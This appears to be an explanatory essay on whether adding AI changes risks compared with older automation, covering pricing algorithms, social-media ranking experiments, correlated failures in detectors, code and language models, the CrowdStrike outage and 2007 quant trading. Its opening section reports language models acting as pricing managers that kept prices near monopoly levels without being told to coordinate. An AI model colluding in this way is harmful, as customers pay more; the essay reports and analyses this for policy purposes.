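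Language models may keep prices above the competitive level without being told to coordinate. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) tested four models as pricing managers in a market with four firms. The instructions told each model to maximise its firm's long-run profit and didn't mention coordination. When all four firms used Claude, they captured 79% of the additional profit that a monopoly would make over competing firms. Gemini reached 72% and DeepSeek 24%. GPT gained nothing, but only because its prices drifted above the monopoly level and drove customers away. Each run lasted 200 rounds, or about eight days if prices are set hourly. Lee used each company's cheapest model with reasoning at its lowest setting, so the ranking may not hold for the strongest models.

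These models' weights were frozen. Between rounds, each model kept only a table of the last 20 rounds and two short notes to itself, a plan and an insight. Its behaviour could still adapt to its rivals, so a regulator who looks only for retraining would classify it as a system that doesn't change. Mixing models from different companies did not reliably reduce collusion either. On average, mixed markets were about as collusive as uniform ones, and only the market in which each firm used a different model was significantly less so.

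It is less clear that punishment held these prices up. Once a market had settled, Gemini responded to only about one in five new undercuts. Lee also reviews work suggesting that some apparent collusion among simpler learning algorithms happens because they experiment too little and get stuck at high prices by mistake. Customers pay more in either case, but a mistake is easier to fix, and a rival could exploit it.

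### What the law reaches

Competition law generally targets agreements between firms. Clark and Ershov note that in most countries a firm would not break the law by independently adopting pricing software, even if that software and a rival's then learned to keep prices high together. The rules that covered the old pricing program still apply to the new one, but they were written for collusion that involves communication.

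American enforcers have concentrated on cases where firms share a tool or data. In the best-known case, plaintiffs accuse RealPage, whose software landlords use to set rents, of helping landlords coordinate. Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026) reports that the US Justice Department reached a proposed settlement with another large landlord in the third quarter of 2026, and that a federal court let a group of states pursue their own claims against RealPage and three landlords. A department official told companies to know what data go into their pricing tools and where the outputs go. This is good advice about shared data, but two companies could follow it and still end up with high prices if their programs learn separately from public prices.

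Some lawmakers want to go further. Terziev and Gulker (2026) object in *Rent-setting algorithms require targeted regulation, not new laws* that the new legislation is fragmented and vague, which leaves platforms and their users unsure what is legal. They write for the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank.

Clark and Ershov suggest that authorities could test pricing programs in simulated markets and flag those that punish price cuts. Authorities could never test human managers this way. But the behaviour can take time to emerge and may depend on which rivals the program faces, so authorities would have to test the program after months of use, against its actual rivals, and repeat the test as it learns.

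### Learning or the goal?

A program told to maximise long-run profit has good reason to avoid a price war, so the goal might be to blame instead of the learning. Calvano and colleagues' experiment partly supports this. When they kept the learning method but made the programs value the next round's profit at only 35% of the current round's, the gain fell from 85% to 16%. Up to 12 of the remaining 16 percentage points could come from rounding, because the 15 available prices did not include the exact competitive price. The short-sighted programs therefore priced almost competitively.

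A long-run profit goal did not raise prices on its own. Programs with this goal but no memory of past prices also stayed near the competitive level, because they could not punish a rival. All of Lee's models received the same instructions, yet the gain ranged from zero to 79%. The survey *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) describes some learning methods that provably reach competitive prices and others that tend to produce prices above that level. A company can therefore keep its goal and reduce the risk by choosing a different method.

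In the simulations, then, high prices required both a far-sighted goal and a learner that could find a strategy to achieve it. Companies usually have the goal before they have the learner. Shop and petrol station owners wanted long-run profit when they used fixed rules, but a rule could only carry out a strategy that somebody had already written down. If a company keeps its goal and replaces the rule with a learner, any new strategy is an effect of adding AI. If it also replaces a narrow instruction, such as matching the cheapest rival, with an order to maximise profit, some of the change comes from the new instruction. In Germany, nobody outside the companies knows which of these happened at each station, so outsiders can't work out how much of the rise in margins came from adding AI and how much from new instructions.

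## Recommender systems: from time order to learned ranking

Social media companies can isolate the effect of adding AI far better than outsiders could at German petrol stations. A feed that lists the newest posts first is already automated, and it follows a simple rule. If a company replaces that rule with learned ranking for a random group of users, it can compare the old automation directly with the new. Both versions order the feed without human approval, so the system's authority hardly changes. Twitter introduced learned ranking in 2016 and kept a random 1% of its users on the old feed.

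### How a ranking system orders a feed

A ranking system starts by gathering candidate posts. A time-ordered feed needs only recent posts from accounts the user follows, but a ranked feed usually adds older posts and some from accounts the user doesn't follow. Switching to a ranked feed therefore usually changes which posts can appear, as well as their order.

A learned component then predicts how the user would respond to each candidate. In April 2023, Twitter's system predicted ten kinds of engagement, such as whether the user would retweet a post, reply to it or spend at least two minutes on it. TikTok's system reportedly predicted how long people would watch a video and whether they would like it or comment.

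The system multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results. In a simplified version:

score = *a* × chance of a click + *b* × chance of a reply + *c* × expected minutes of viewing

Suppose *a* and *c* are both 1, and the company is deciding how much weight to give replies. With invented predictions for two posts, the scores are:

| | Chance of a click | Chance of a reply | Minutes of viewing | Score if *b* = 10 | Score if *b* = 1 |
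|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of a friend's garden | 20% | 1% | 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Angry post about a politician | 10% | 5% | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.25 |

With the high weight on replies, the angry post comes first, although the user is only half as likely to click on it as on the garden post; with the low weight, the garden post comes first. The weights reflect what the company wants, and its staff can read and change them. The predictions come from the learned component, and nobody can tell from inspecting it why it predicts that this user will reply to the angry post.

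Finally, the system records what the user does, and those clicks and replies become training data for the next version of the model.

A time-ordered feed can bury an important post under a hundred newer ones, and accounts that post constantly can fill it. But the feed doesn't change based on which posts a user lingers on.

### What Twitter's ranking amplified

The 1% of users whom Twitter held back included nearly two million accounts that were active each day. Huszár, Hardt and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, compared them with a sample of users who had the ranked feed. They looked at tweets by legislators in seven countries between April and August 2020, and measured how much further the tweets spread with ranking:

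amplification = (share of ranked users who saw the tweets ÷ share of time-ordered users who saw them) − 1

If 10% of the time-ordered group and 20% of the ranked group saw a party's tweets, the amplification is 100%. Ranking amplified all the major parties' tweets, but by very different amounts. In Canada, amplification was 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals. In Britain, it was 176% for the Conservatives and 112% for Labour. In six of the seven countries, the largest mainstream party on the right gained more than its counterpart on the left. The exception was Germany, where the difference was not statistically significant.

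Far-left and far-right parties generally gained less from ranking than moderate parties in the same country, although many people had assumed that ranking favoured the extremes. The researchers could not explain the right's advantage, which disappeared when they compared individual politicians instead of whole parties. The two comparisons can give different results because politicians in the same party may reach overlapping audiences.

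Even this experiment did not preserve a perfect baseline. Users with the time-ordered feed still saw retweets from friends whose own feeds were ranked, so ranking indirectly affected the control group too. Huszár and colleagues think they probably underestimated the effect for this reason. Twitter also used differences between the groups to improve its ranking, so the treatment kept changing.

A party's larger audience isn't a harm in itself. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023; journal version 2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues studied what kind of post gains from ranking. They recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023 and collected the first ten tweets from each user's ranked feed and the ten newest from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all of their tweets in random order, without knowing which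 feed each came from.

Milli and colleagues report differences in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much ratings normally vary. If ratings follow a bell curve, a rise of 0.24 SD takes an average tweet to the level of one that used to rank about 59th out of 100. Compared with the time-ordered tweets:

- Political tweets in the ranked feed were more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, both by 0.24 SD.
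- Tweets in the ranked feed expressed more anger, by 0.47 SD overall and 0.75 SD among political tweets.
- Readers felt worse about their political opponents after reading the ranked political tweets, by 0.17 SD.

Users liked the ranked tweets very slightly more than the time-ordered ones overall (0.06 SD), but they liked the ranked political tweets less (0.18 SD). Ranking also made people spend more time on the platform, according to Twitter's own earlier experiments, even though it showed them political tweets they said they would rather not see.

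The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and they rated tweets one at a time in a survey rather than while scrolling. The study also measured their feelings only at that moment, so the bad feelings may have faded soon afterward.

### Switching ranking off, and switching it on

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) tested longer-lasting effects in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*. During the 2020 US election, they moved a sample of consenting Facebook and Instagram users from ranked feeds to time-ordered ones for three months. These users spent substantially less time on the platforms. On both platforms they saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, though on Facebook they also saw less uncivil content and more from moderate friends. The switch did not significantly change their political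 knowledge, views on issues or hostility towards the other party (affective polarisation).

The result suggests that ranking had little political effect and even protected users from some bad information. But it's better evidence about the effects of removing learned ranking than of adding it. A commentary in Tech Policy Press points out that the pool of posts Facebook could show had expanded with ranking in place. By 2020 it included posts from every group a user had joined and comments by every friend, which are unbearable in time order. A time-ordered feed drawn from this pool therefore differed from the one Facebook had before ranking.

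Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, tested both directions at once. In the summer of 2023, they paid American users of X, the renamed Twitter, to stay on either the ranked or the time-ordered feed for about seven weeks. The researchers chose the feed at random and worked without X's help. Of the 4,965 people who finished, 24% had been using the time-ordered feed beforehand. This gave four groups:

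| Share of users who | Time order throughout | Switched to ranking | Ranking throughout | Switched to time order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thought the criminal investigations of Donald Trump were unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Expressed negative sentiment about Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

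People who switched to ranking became more conservative on these questions than those who stayed on time order. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, the difference was 0.12 standard deviations. People who switched away from ranking did not change significantly. As on Facebook, neither switch changed affective polarisation or which party people identified with.

The differences between the posts in the two feeds fit these results. Gauthier and colleagues recorded the first 100 posts in each feed for several hundred participants. Conservative posts were about 20% more common in the ranked feed, and liberal posts about 3% more common. Posts from political activists were 27% more common, while posts from news organisations were 58% less common.

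Compared with time order, seven weeks of learned ranking moved users' opinions in a conservative direction. Neither a more conservative opinion nor a more liberal one is a harm, but the shift matters to the claim that adding AI leaves the risks unchanged, because users had not asked for it. A time-ordered feed can also be biased, but the user creates that bias by choosing whom to follow.

### Why the experiments disagree

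The direction of the switch probably explains much of the difference between Facebook and X. Users who got the ranked feed on X began to follow conservative activists they saw there, and these accounts stay in a user's feed after a return to time order. By the end of the experiment, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 60% higher in these users' *time-ordered* feeds than in those of people who had never switched. Someone who turns ranking off after years of using it therefore doesn't return to the old baseline, so a lack of change doesn't show that the ranking never had an effect.

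One weakness of this explanation is that Gauthier and colleagues assigned the new feed at random but not the old one. People who had chosen time order were older and better educated, and they may also have been easier to persuade for other reasons. The results held when the researchers adjusted for known characteristics, but the researchers can't rule out differences in personality. Many of these users had probably also tried the ranked feed before, since it was the default. The users whom Twitter kept on the time-ordered feed in 2016 had never had the ranked one, which makes them the best comparison group, but Huszár and colleagues measured what these users saw without measuring whether their beliefs changed.

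The platforms also differ. X is unusually political, and its ranking favoured conservative posts in 2023. A system that favoured both sides equally might not have shifted opinions on average. Huszár and colleagues found an advantage for the right before Elon Musk bought the company in 2022, so his ownership may not explain the tilt.

The results also depend on which outcome a study measures. An opinion about a current court case can shift within weeks, whereas people tend to keep their party for decades. Milli and colleagues asked how readers felt immediately after each tweet, and Guess and colleagues asked about general attitudes over several months, so both sets of findings could be right.

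All of these experiments compare two groups on the same platform, so they can't detect a change that reaches both. If ranking shows angry posts to more people, politicians and journalists may learn to write more of them, and then users with a time-ordered feed will see them too.

### Was it the learning or the objective?

A company that replaces time order with a ranked feed usually adds a learned component and also starts to optimise for engagement, which the old rule did not do. If the objective caused the problems, the company could keep the machine learning and give it a better objective.

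Milli and colleagues tried a version of this by taking the roughly 20 tweets that each user had rated and picking the ten that the user most wanted to see. This selection was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the engagement-based feed. But the improvement came almost entirely from removing tweets by the user's political opponents and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the opponents were as common as before, and users felt no better about those opponents after reading the selection. When they broke ties between equally popular tweets in favour of the less hostile one, hostility fell a great deal without this drawback.

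This is good evidence that the objective affects which posts appear, though it isn't quite a test of a learned system with a new objective. The selection used people's actual answers, while a real platform would have to predict those answers for millions of posts that nobody has rated. About half of the available tweets had also come from the engagement-based feed.

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments on live X feeds, in which a browser extension rearranged the output of X's learned ranking. A language model checked each political post for eight signs of hostility to opponents or to democracy, such as support for undemocratic practices, and flagged posts with at least four. In one experiment the extension moved the flagged posts far down the feed, and in the other it inserted more of them. Control groups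 kept X's original order.

The trial lasted ten days in the summer of 2024, with the changes active for the last seven, and 1,256 people completed it. Participants rated their feelings towards the other party on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm):

| | Change in exposure to flagged posts | Change in warmth towards the other party | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer hostile posts | −91% | +2.1 degrees | 0.2 to 4.1 |
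| More hostile posts | +23% | −2.5 degrees | −4.8 to −0.2 |

The researchers estimate that American partisans took about three years to cool by two degrees. The intervals nearly include zero, so the true effects could be much smaller. Nobody knows whether the effects would last, and the changes in anger and sadness that participants reported while scrolling had disappeared by the final survey.

The trial changed affective polarisation in a week, whereas switching feeds on X for seven weeks had not. This is probably because Piccardi and colleagues targeted hostile posts directly, while switching between ranking and time order changes many things at once, and some of the effects may cancel out. Targeting hostile posts might also cost a company little, since participants did not spend significantly less time on X or share significantly fewer posts. However, the trial was too small to rule out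 a modest commercial loss.

Changing what a ranking system aims for does not always affect users' attitudes. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* describes another experiment from the 2020 election, which kept Facebook's ranking but cut content from like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 users. The users saw less uncivil language and more content from the other side, but eight measures of their political attitudes did not change detectably. This may be because hostility matters more than which side a post comes from.

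The same technique can therefore make a feed more or less hostile depending on its aim, and Piccardi and colleagues used additional AI to reduce the harm. This supports a limited form of the argument that risk depends on purpose, but adding AI still makes a difference, because the old time-order rule could not optimize for engagement at all.

A company could have pursued the same goal without machine learning, for instance by listing the posts with the most replies first. Such a rule would also favour quarrels, but it would show everyone the same ones, whereas a learned component can find the ones each user will join. None of these experiments included a "most replies first" feed, so they can't show how much of the extra hostility such a rule would have produced by itself. As with pricing programs, the company sets the goal, and learning lets the system pursue it in far more detail.

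### What regulators and juries have found

The law has recently concentrated on a different harm, the effect of feeds on users' mental health. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks that their design creates, including the design of recommender systems (Article 34), and to take reasonable and effective measures against them (Article 35). In 2026 the European Commission reached several preliminary findings under these articles:

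- On 6 February it objected to TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations, as the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) sets out.
- On 10 July it objected to the same features on Instagram and Facebook. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026), Meta had disregarded information about how long minors use the apps at night, and its time-management tools were too easy to dismiss.
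- On 6 November it objected to the "rabbit hole effect" of TikTok's main feed. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes how interacting with one kind of video brings more of the same, which can harm vulnerable users if the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image.

Isola (2026) notes in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that the November findings also have implications for other large platforms with similar feeds. The Commission is still investigating rabbit holes on Facebook and Instagram.

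The companies can inspect the evidence and reply before the Commission makes a final decision, which could bring a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. TikTok called the February findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, 2026) and the November findings "fundamentally inaccurate" (Euronews, *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'*, 2026). Some lawyers have doubts too. *Press-Release Governance* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) questions the legal basis of the findings against Meta.

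On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a young user, one day after a verdict against Meta in New Mexico (Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) covers both). The Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million in damages. The judge refused to overturn that verdict in June (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), and both companies had appealed by mid-July (1290 WJNO, *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict*, 2026). Meta disputes that it designed its platforms to hook young people without concern for their well-being.

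Findings about "addictive design" are weak evidence about learned ranking, because they combine it with infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications, which can be added to a time-ordered feed without AI. The November findings are more relevant, since a rabbit hole of this kind depends on a system that reacts to what the user watches. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, reports that EU officials knew of no earlier enforcement action anywhere against an engagement-based recommender system. Martin also writes that TikTok had identified some of these problems in its risk assessments, but that investigators thought it had not analysed them properly.

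The evidence on rabbit holes is mixed. Later studies found that users often reached extremist YouTube channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, though many people had blamed YouTube's recommendations. The experiments with time-ordered feeds can't settle the question for TikTok. Gauthier and colleagues found no significant effect on well-being, but their participants were about 50 on average, and an average over thousands of adults could easily hide serious harm to a few vulnerable teenagers.

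The Commission wants Meta to make its recommendations "less engagement-oriented", which would keep the learned component but change its objective. The trial by Piccardi and colleagues suggests that such a change can reduce political hostility. The platforms could use random assignment, as Twitter did in 2016, to test whether it would also help a 14-year-old who keeps watching videos about dieting.

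## Correlated behaviour: when many systems fail together

Even a good randomised trial doesn't show whether failures will happen at the same time. Suppose a road tunnel has two fire detectors, and the alarm stays silent only if both miss the fire. If each misses 1% of fires, the pair could miss between 0% and 1% of fires, depending on how much the misses overlap. If the misses are independent, the pair misses 0.01% (1% × 1%). Testing each detector separately would give the same 1% miss rate in all these cases, and longer tests wouldn't narrow the range.

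Regulators mostly assess one system at a time. Nuclear analysts look for components that could fail from the same cause, such as those that share a manufacturer or an environment. But according to the NRC, the most common approach considers only redundant components within the same system.

### How failures come to coincide

Systems can fail together because they share a component, because their makers used similar data or methods, or because they react to the same signal. Each cause needs a different remedy.

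If two detectors in a tunnel run the same model, one bad update can disable both. The operator can avoid this by buying the second detector from another vendor, provided that vendor doesn't license the same model.

Two vendors may also train separate models on the same public videos of fires. If the videos show few burning car batteries, both models may miss a battery fire. Buying from both vendors doesn't solve this problem, and reviewing either company's code wouldn't reveal it.

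Systems that react to the same signal can cause harm even when none of them malfunctions. If 100,000 car chargers switch on when the price of electricity falls below a certain level, they could overload the local grid, although each does what its owner wants. Simple rules can cause this as easily as AI. Trading programs that reacted to the same falling prices worsened market disruptions in 2007 and 2010. Using chargers from a second vendor wouldn't help if they responded to the same price, but adding a random delay before each charger starts would.

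### The beta-factor model

Rausand and Lundteigen explain in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* that redundancy can fail to protect a system when one shared cause makes several units fail. They add that the nuclear industry led the way in studying these common-cause failures, with a first guideline in 1975.

The simplest way to estimate their effect is the beta-factor model. Each unit fails with probability *p*, and a fraction *b* of its failures comes from a cause that hits every unit at once. For two units:

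chance that both fail ≈ ((1 − *b*)*p*)² + *bp*

The squared term is the chance that both units happen to fail separately, and *bp* is the chance of a shared failure. With invented numbers for the tunnel, where learned detectors replace rule-based ones:

| | Chance that one detector misses a fire (*p*) | Shared fraction (*b*) | Chance that both miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based detectors | 0.001 | 0.01 | about 0.000011 |
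| Learned detectors | 0.0005 | 0.1 | about 0.00005 |

Each learned detector is twice as reliable as the old one, but a pair of them fails four to five times as often as the old pair. In this example, the upgrade makes the tunnel safer only if the shared fraction stays below about 2%. A third learned detector of the same kind would hardly help, because almost all the remaining risk comes from the shared cause.

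In the model described in PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a shared cause always disables every unit. Real causes sometimes disable only some, and the NRC's handbook for risk analysts also covers more detailed models.

The bigger difficulty is measuring *b*. By the rule of three, the operator would need 300,000 test fires without a joint miss to show that the pair misses fewer than one in 100,000. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, for software that must be extremely reliable, no experiment can justify assuming that separate versions fail independently.

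### Separate programmers, same mistakes

Engineers once hoped to avoid shared bugs by having separate teams write versions of the same program and putting their outputs to a vote, a method called N-version programming. The Airbus A310, for example, used two separately written programs to control its slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests to be accepted. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a well-tested reference program.

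Twenty-three of the programs were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together in 1,255 cases. If they had failed independently, only about 126 such cases would be expected from their individual failure rates. In two cases, eight programs failed at once. Four programmers had compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Programs from different universities shared faults, and Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people get them wrong in the same way.

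So failures were already correlated before AI, even without shared code. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents instead of the students. The agents used 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of their programs passed the 200 tests. At least two programs failed together in 429 of a million cases, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

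That is a smaller excess than in 1986, but a few very bad programs can strongly affect this ratio. The overlap between pairs is more informative. Of the 48 programs, 21 failed at least once, and in 121 of the 210 possible pairs of these 21, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. No pair did so in 1986, since no two of the faulty programs even had the same number of failures. The most common mistake in 2026 was to compute the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

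More of the AI agents' programs had no observed failures (56%, compared with 22% of the students' programs), but the agents' faulty programs were more alike. This result comes from only one programming task, and the agents wrote conventional code, so it may not carry over to learned components such as the fire detectors.

### When a better algorithm leaves both firms worse off

A shared component can do harm even if it never breaks down. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, studied algorithmic monoculture, in which competing firms all rely on the same algorithm. In their main model, two firms each hire one person. Each firm can use its own ranking of the candidates or a shared one that is more accurate. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate who is still available.

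Suppose there are three candidates, one of whom is much better than the other two. With invented numbers, each firm's own program ranks this star first 60% of the time, second 20% and last 20%. The shared algorithm does so 65%, 20% and 15% of the time. Each firm's chance of hiring the star is then:

| | Rival uses its own program | Rival uses the shared algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own program | 44% | 42.25% |
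| Firm uses the shared algorithm | 47.5% | 42.5% |

A firm does better with the shared algorithm whatever its rival does. Both firms therefore adopt it, and each ends up with a 42.5% chance instead of 44%.

This is because the star is evaluated only once when the firms share a ranking. If that ranking puts the star last, which happens 15% of the time, neither firm hires them. With separate programs, the first firm overlooks the star 40% of the time, but the second firm then has a 70% chance of choosing the star over the other remaining candidate. Both firms therefore overlook the star only 12% of the time (40% × 30%).

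Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, however accurate the firms' own rankings are, such a trap exists if two conditions hold. One condition is that when two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, the top choice of either is still better on average than its second choice. The other is that a firm choosing second does better if the firm before it used a less accurate ranking. Several standard models of ranking meet these conditions, but in one well-known model sharing an algorithm makes no difference. If the shared algorithm is accurate enough, both firms gain from it.

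The losses in the paper's examples are mostly small. In one with three candidates, the firms' combined benefit falls by about 4%. The paper uses human evaluators as its baseline, but the proof requires only that the baseline rankings be less accurate and independent of each other. It therefore also covers firms that replace their own older screening programs with one vendor's AI, as long as those programs did not already make the same mistakes as each other.

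Raghavan has since played down the danger in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026), which responds to the worry that one algorithm could shut people out of every job. Hedden and Raghavan point out that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people end up without one whether or not firms share an algorithm. They accept that several different algorithms contain more information than one of similar quality, but argue that a single algorithm combining them all could do at least as well. They are unsure whether anyone could build it in practice. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also finds no serious risk to overall welfare in the kind of hiring market it models.

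These arguments are reassuring about hiring, where someone else gets the job if two firms overlook the same candidate. They don't extend to safety equipment, because nobody benefits when two detectors miss the same fire.

### Do different AI models make the same mistakes?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two language models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both get it wrong. On HELM, a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if the models had picked wrong answers at random. On a leaderboard of 349 models run by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

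Models from the same company or with the same base architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for company and architecture. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, chose the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the models were related. A customer who bought from both companies as a safeguard would have gained almost no protection on these questions.

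Random guessing is a weak baseline, however, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Suppose 80% of the models that make a mistake choose the same one of the three wrong answers, and 10% choose each of the others. Two models that answer independently will then give the same wrong answer on 66% of the questions they both get wrong (0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1²).

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the data with a statistical model that allows some questions and answers to be harder than others. The excess agreement became much smaller, and for some pairs on HELM it turned slightly negative. On the Hugging Face data, some excess agreement remained, and the models clustered by developer and model family. They also warn that this method can hide excess agreement, because if every model in a collection shares a blind spot, the questions affected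 by it will look difficult.

The correction matters for finding the cause of joint errors, but two detectors that both miss battery fires leave the tunnel unprotected against them, whether the detectors learned from the same videos or such fires are hard to spot. To judge whether AI made the tunnel less safe, the operator would need to know whether the old detectors also missed these fires.

Newer models still share many errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested models on legal questions and found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. The best single model was right on 90.5%. Weaker models can also lower the accuracy of a vote, so shared errors may not explain the whole shortfall.

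Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm used a language model to rank real CVs for the same job and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms had chosen at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interview. When the firms used a random mix of language models, about 20% received none. Some of these people were probably unsuitable and would be rejected repeatedly by any sensible screening method. But Kim and colleagues note that few researchers have studied how the errors of different firms' algorithms overlap, even though cities such as New York require companies to audit hiring algorithms.

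### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its Falcon software, which watches computers for signs of an attack. The update crashed more than 8.5 million Windows machines, according to Vumetric's *CrowdStrike engages external experts, details causes of massive outage* (2024). Cybersecurity Help's *CrowdStrike publishes final root cause analysis of Falcon Sensor outages* lists airlines, banks and health services among the victims.

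The cause was an ordinary programming error. One part of the software expected 21 inputs, but another supplied only 20, according to Cyber Security News' *CrowdStrike Publishes Technical Root Cause Analysis of Faulty Falcon Update*. Earlier updates had accepted anything in the 21st position, which helped to hide the mismatch from testers. SC Magazine UK reports that the part that read the faulty file used regular expressions. Programmers have used these search patterns for decades, so the failure did not depend on opaque learned behaviour.

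The outage shows that millions of systems could already fail in one morning because they shared a vendor, so anyone who blames AI for that kind of risk has to show that AI increased it above this baseline. The outage also shows the value of diversity, since CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* confirms that machines running Linux or macOS did not use the file and were unaffected.

AI could still make such a failure harder to contain. Crashes are obvious within minutes, so a vendor can limit them by updating a few machines first. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1% of the affected machines and waited, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. But a learned component that starts to overlook one kind of attack keeps running normally, so the vendor may see no reason to stop the release. CrowdStrike added the missing check in six days, according to its *Executive Summary Root Cause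 Analysis Channel File 291* (2024), and repairing a learned component may take longer.

### What AI adds, and what diversity costs

The studies of language models compare them with each other or with chance, not with the rules that a learned component replaces, so they can't show how much an AI upgrade raises the shared fraction *b*. There is good reason to expect *b* to rise where many vendors build on a few base models, because products that look separate may then contain the same component. The most accurate models also make similar errors, which suggests that correlation could grow as vendors improve their products.

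But learned components don't have to fail on the same cases. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites research showing that many tasks have several equally accurate models that disagree about individual cases. A vendor could look for two such models and pair them without losing accuracy.

AI can also make diversity cheaper. The cost of writing a program used to rise roughly in proportion to the number of versions, but language models have greatly reduced the cost of extra versions, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) points out. In the experiment by Ron and colleagues, a single program failed 387 times per million cases on average, while groups of three that decided by majority vote failed 131 times.

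Voting among several versions of a program helps less when the same model wrote them all. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models, many of them small or fairly old, write programs for 224 problems. Voting among five programs achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, but only 24% when all five came from the same model. Changing the programming language or the wording of the request made much less difference than changing the model. Failures also overlapped more on extreme inputs, such as the largest values a program had to handle, where a backup is often most useful.

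Diversity can also reduce accuracy if it means using a weaker model. In Kim and colleagues' simulated job market, firms made their best hires when each used one of the latest models, even though those models made more similar errors than a random mix of models did.

A company that upgrades a system can also keep part of the old one. The tunnel operator could install one learned detector and leave one rule-based heat detector in place. The learned detector looks for flames and smoke, while the heat detector measures temperature, so suppose that only 1% of the fires the learned detector misses also defeat the heat detector for the same reason. With the earlier failure rates, the mixed pair would miss about 5.5 fires in a million, which is half as many as two old detectors and about a ninth as many as two learned ones. The operator would have to maintain two kinds of equipment and might get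 more false alarms, since either detector could close the tunnel.

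## Algorithmic trading before and after machine learning

No one can decide for a whole financial market to keep old software running beside the new, as a tunnel operator can with detectors, because each firm picks its own software and keeps the details secret. Markets also have a long record of separate programs acting at the same moment, much of it from before modern AI. The baseline for judging AI in trading is therefore what conventional programs did in 2007, 2010 and 2012.

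### August 2007: many funds, one portfolio

In the second week of August 2007, some of the most consistently profitable hedge funds suddenly lost a lot of money. Press reports put their losses for the month so far at 5% to 30%. These were quantitative funds, whose computer models picked hundreds of shares to buy and hundreds to sell short (a bet that a share will fall). The two sides were about equal in size, so a rise or fall in the whole market should hardly have affected them. The American market rose on 7 and 8 August, when the losses began.

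Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, could not see the funds' books, so they simulated a very simple strategy of the same type. Each day it buys the shares that did worse than average the day before and sells short those that did better. With *N* shares, the rule is:

weight of a share = −(1/*N*) × (its return yesterday − the average return yesterday)

This rule lost 1.16% on 7 August, 2.83% on the 8th and 2.86% on the 9th. Measured against its volatility in 2006, the three-day loss was 7.6 standard deviations, which should almost never happen. Real funds lost more because they had borrowed. As more money went into such strategies, the rule's average daily return fell from 1.38% in 1995 to 0.13% in 2007, and funds typically borrowed more to keep their profits up. A fund that followed the rule with long and short positions worth eight times its capital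 would have lost 27% in three days, then gained 24% on 10 August if it still held its positions.

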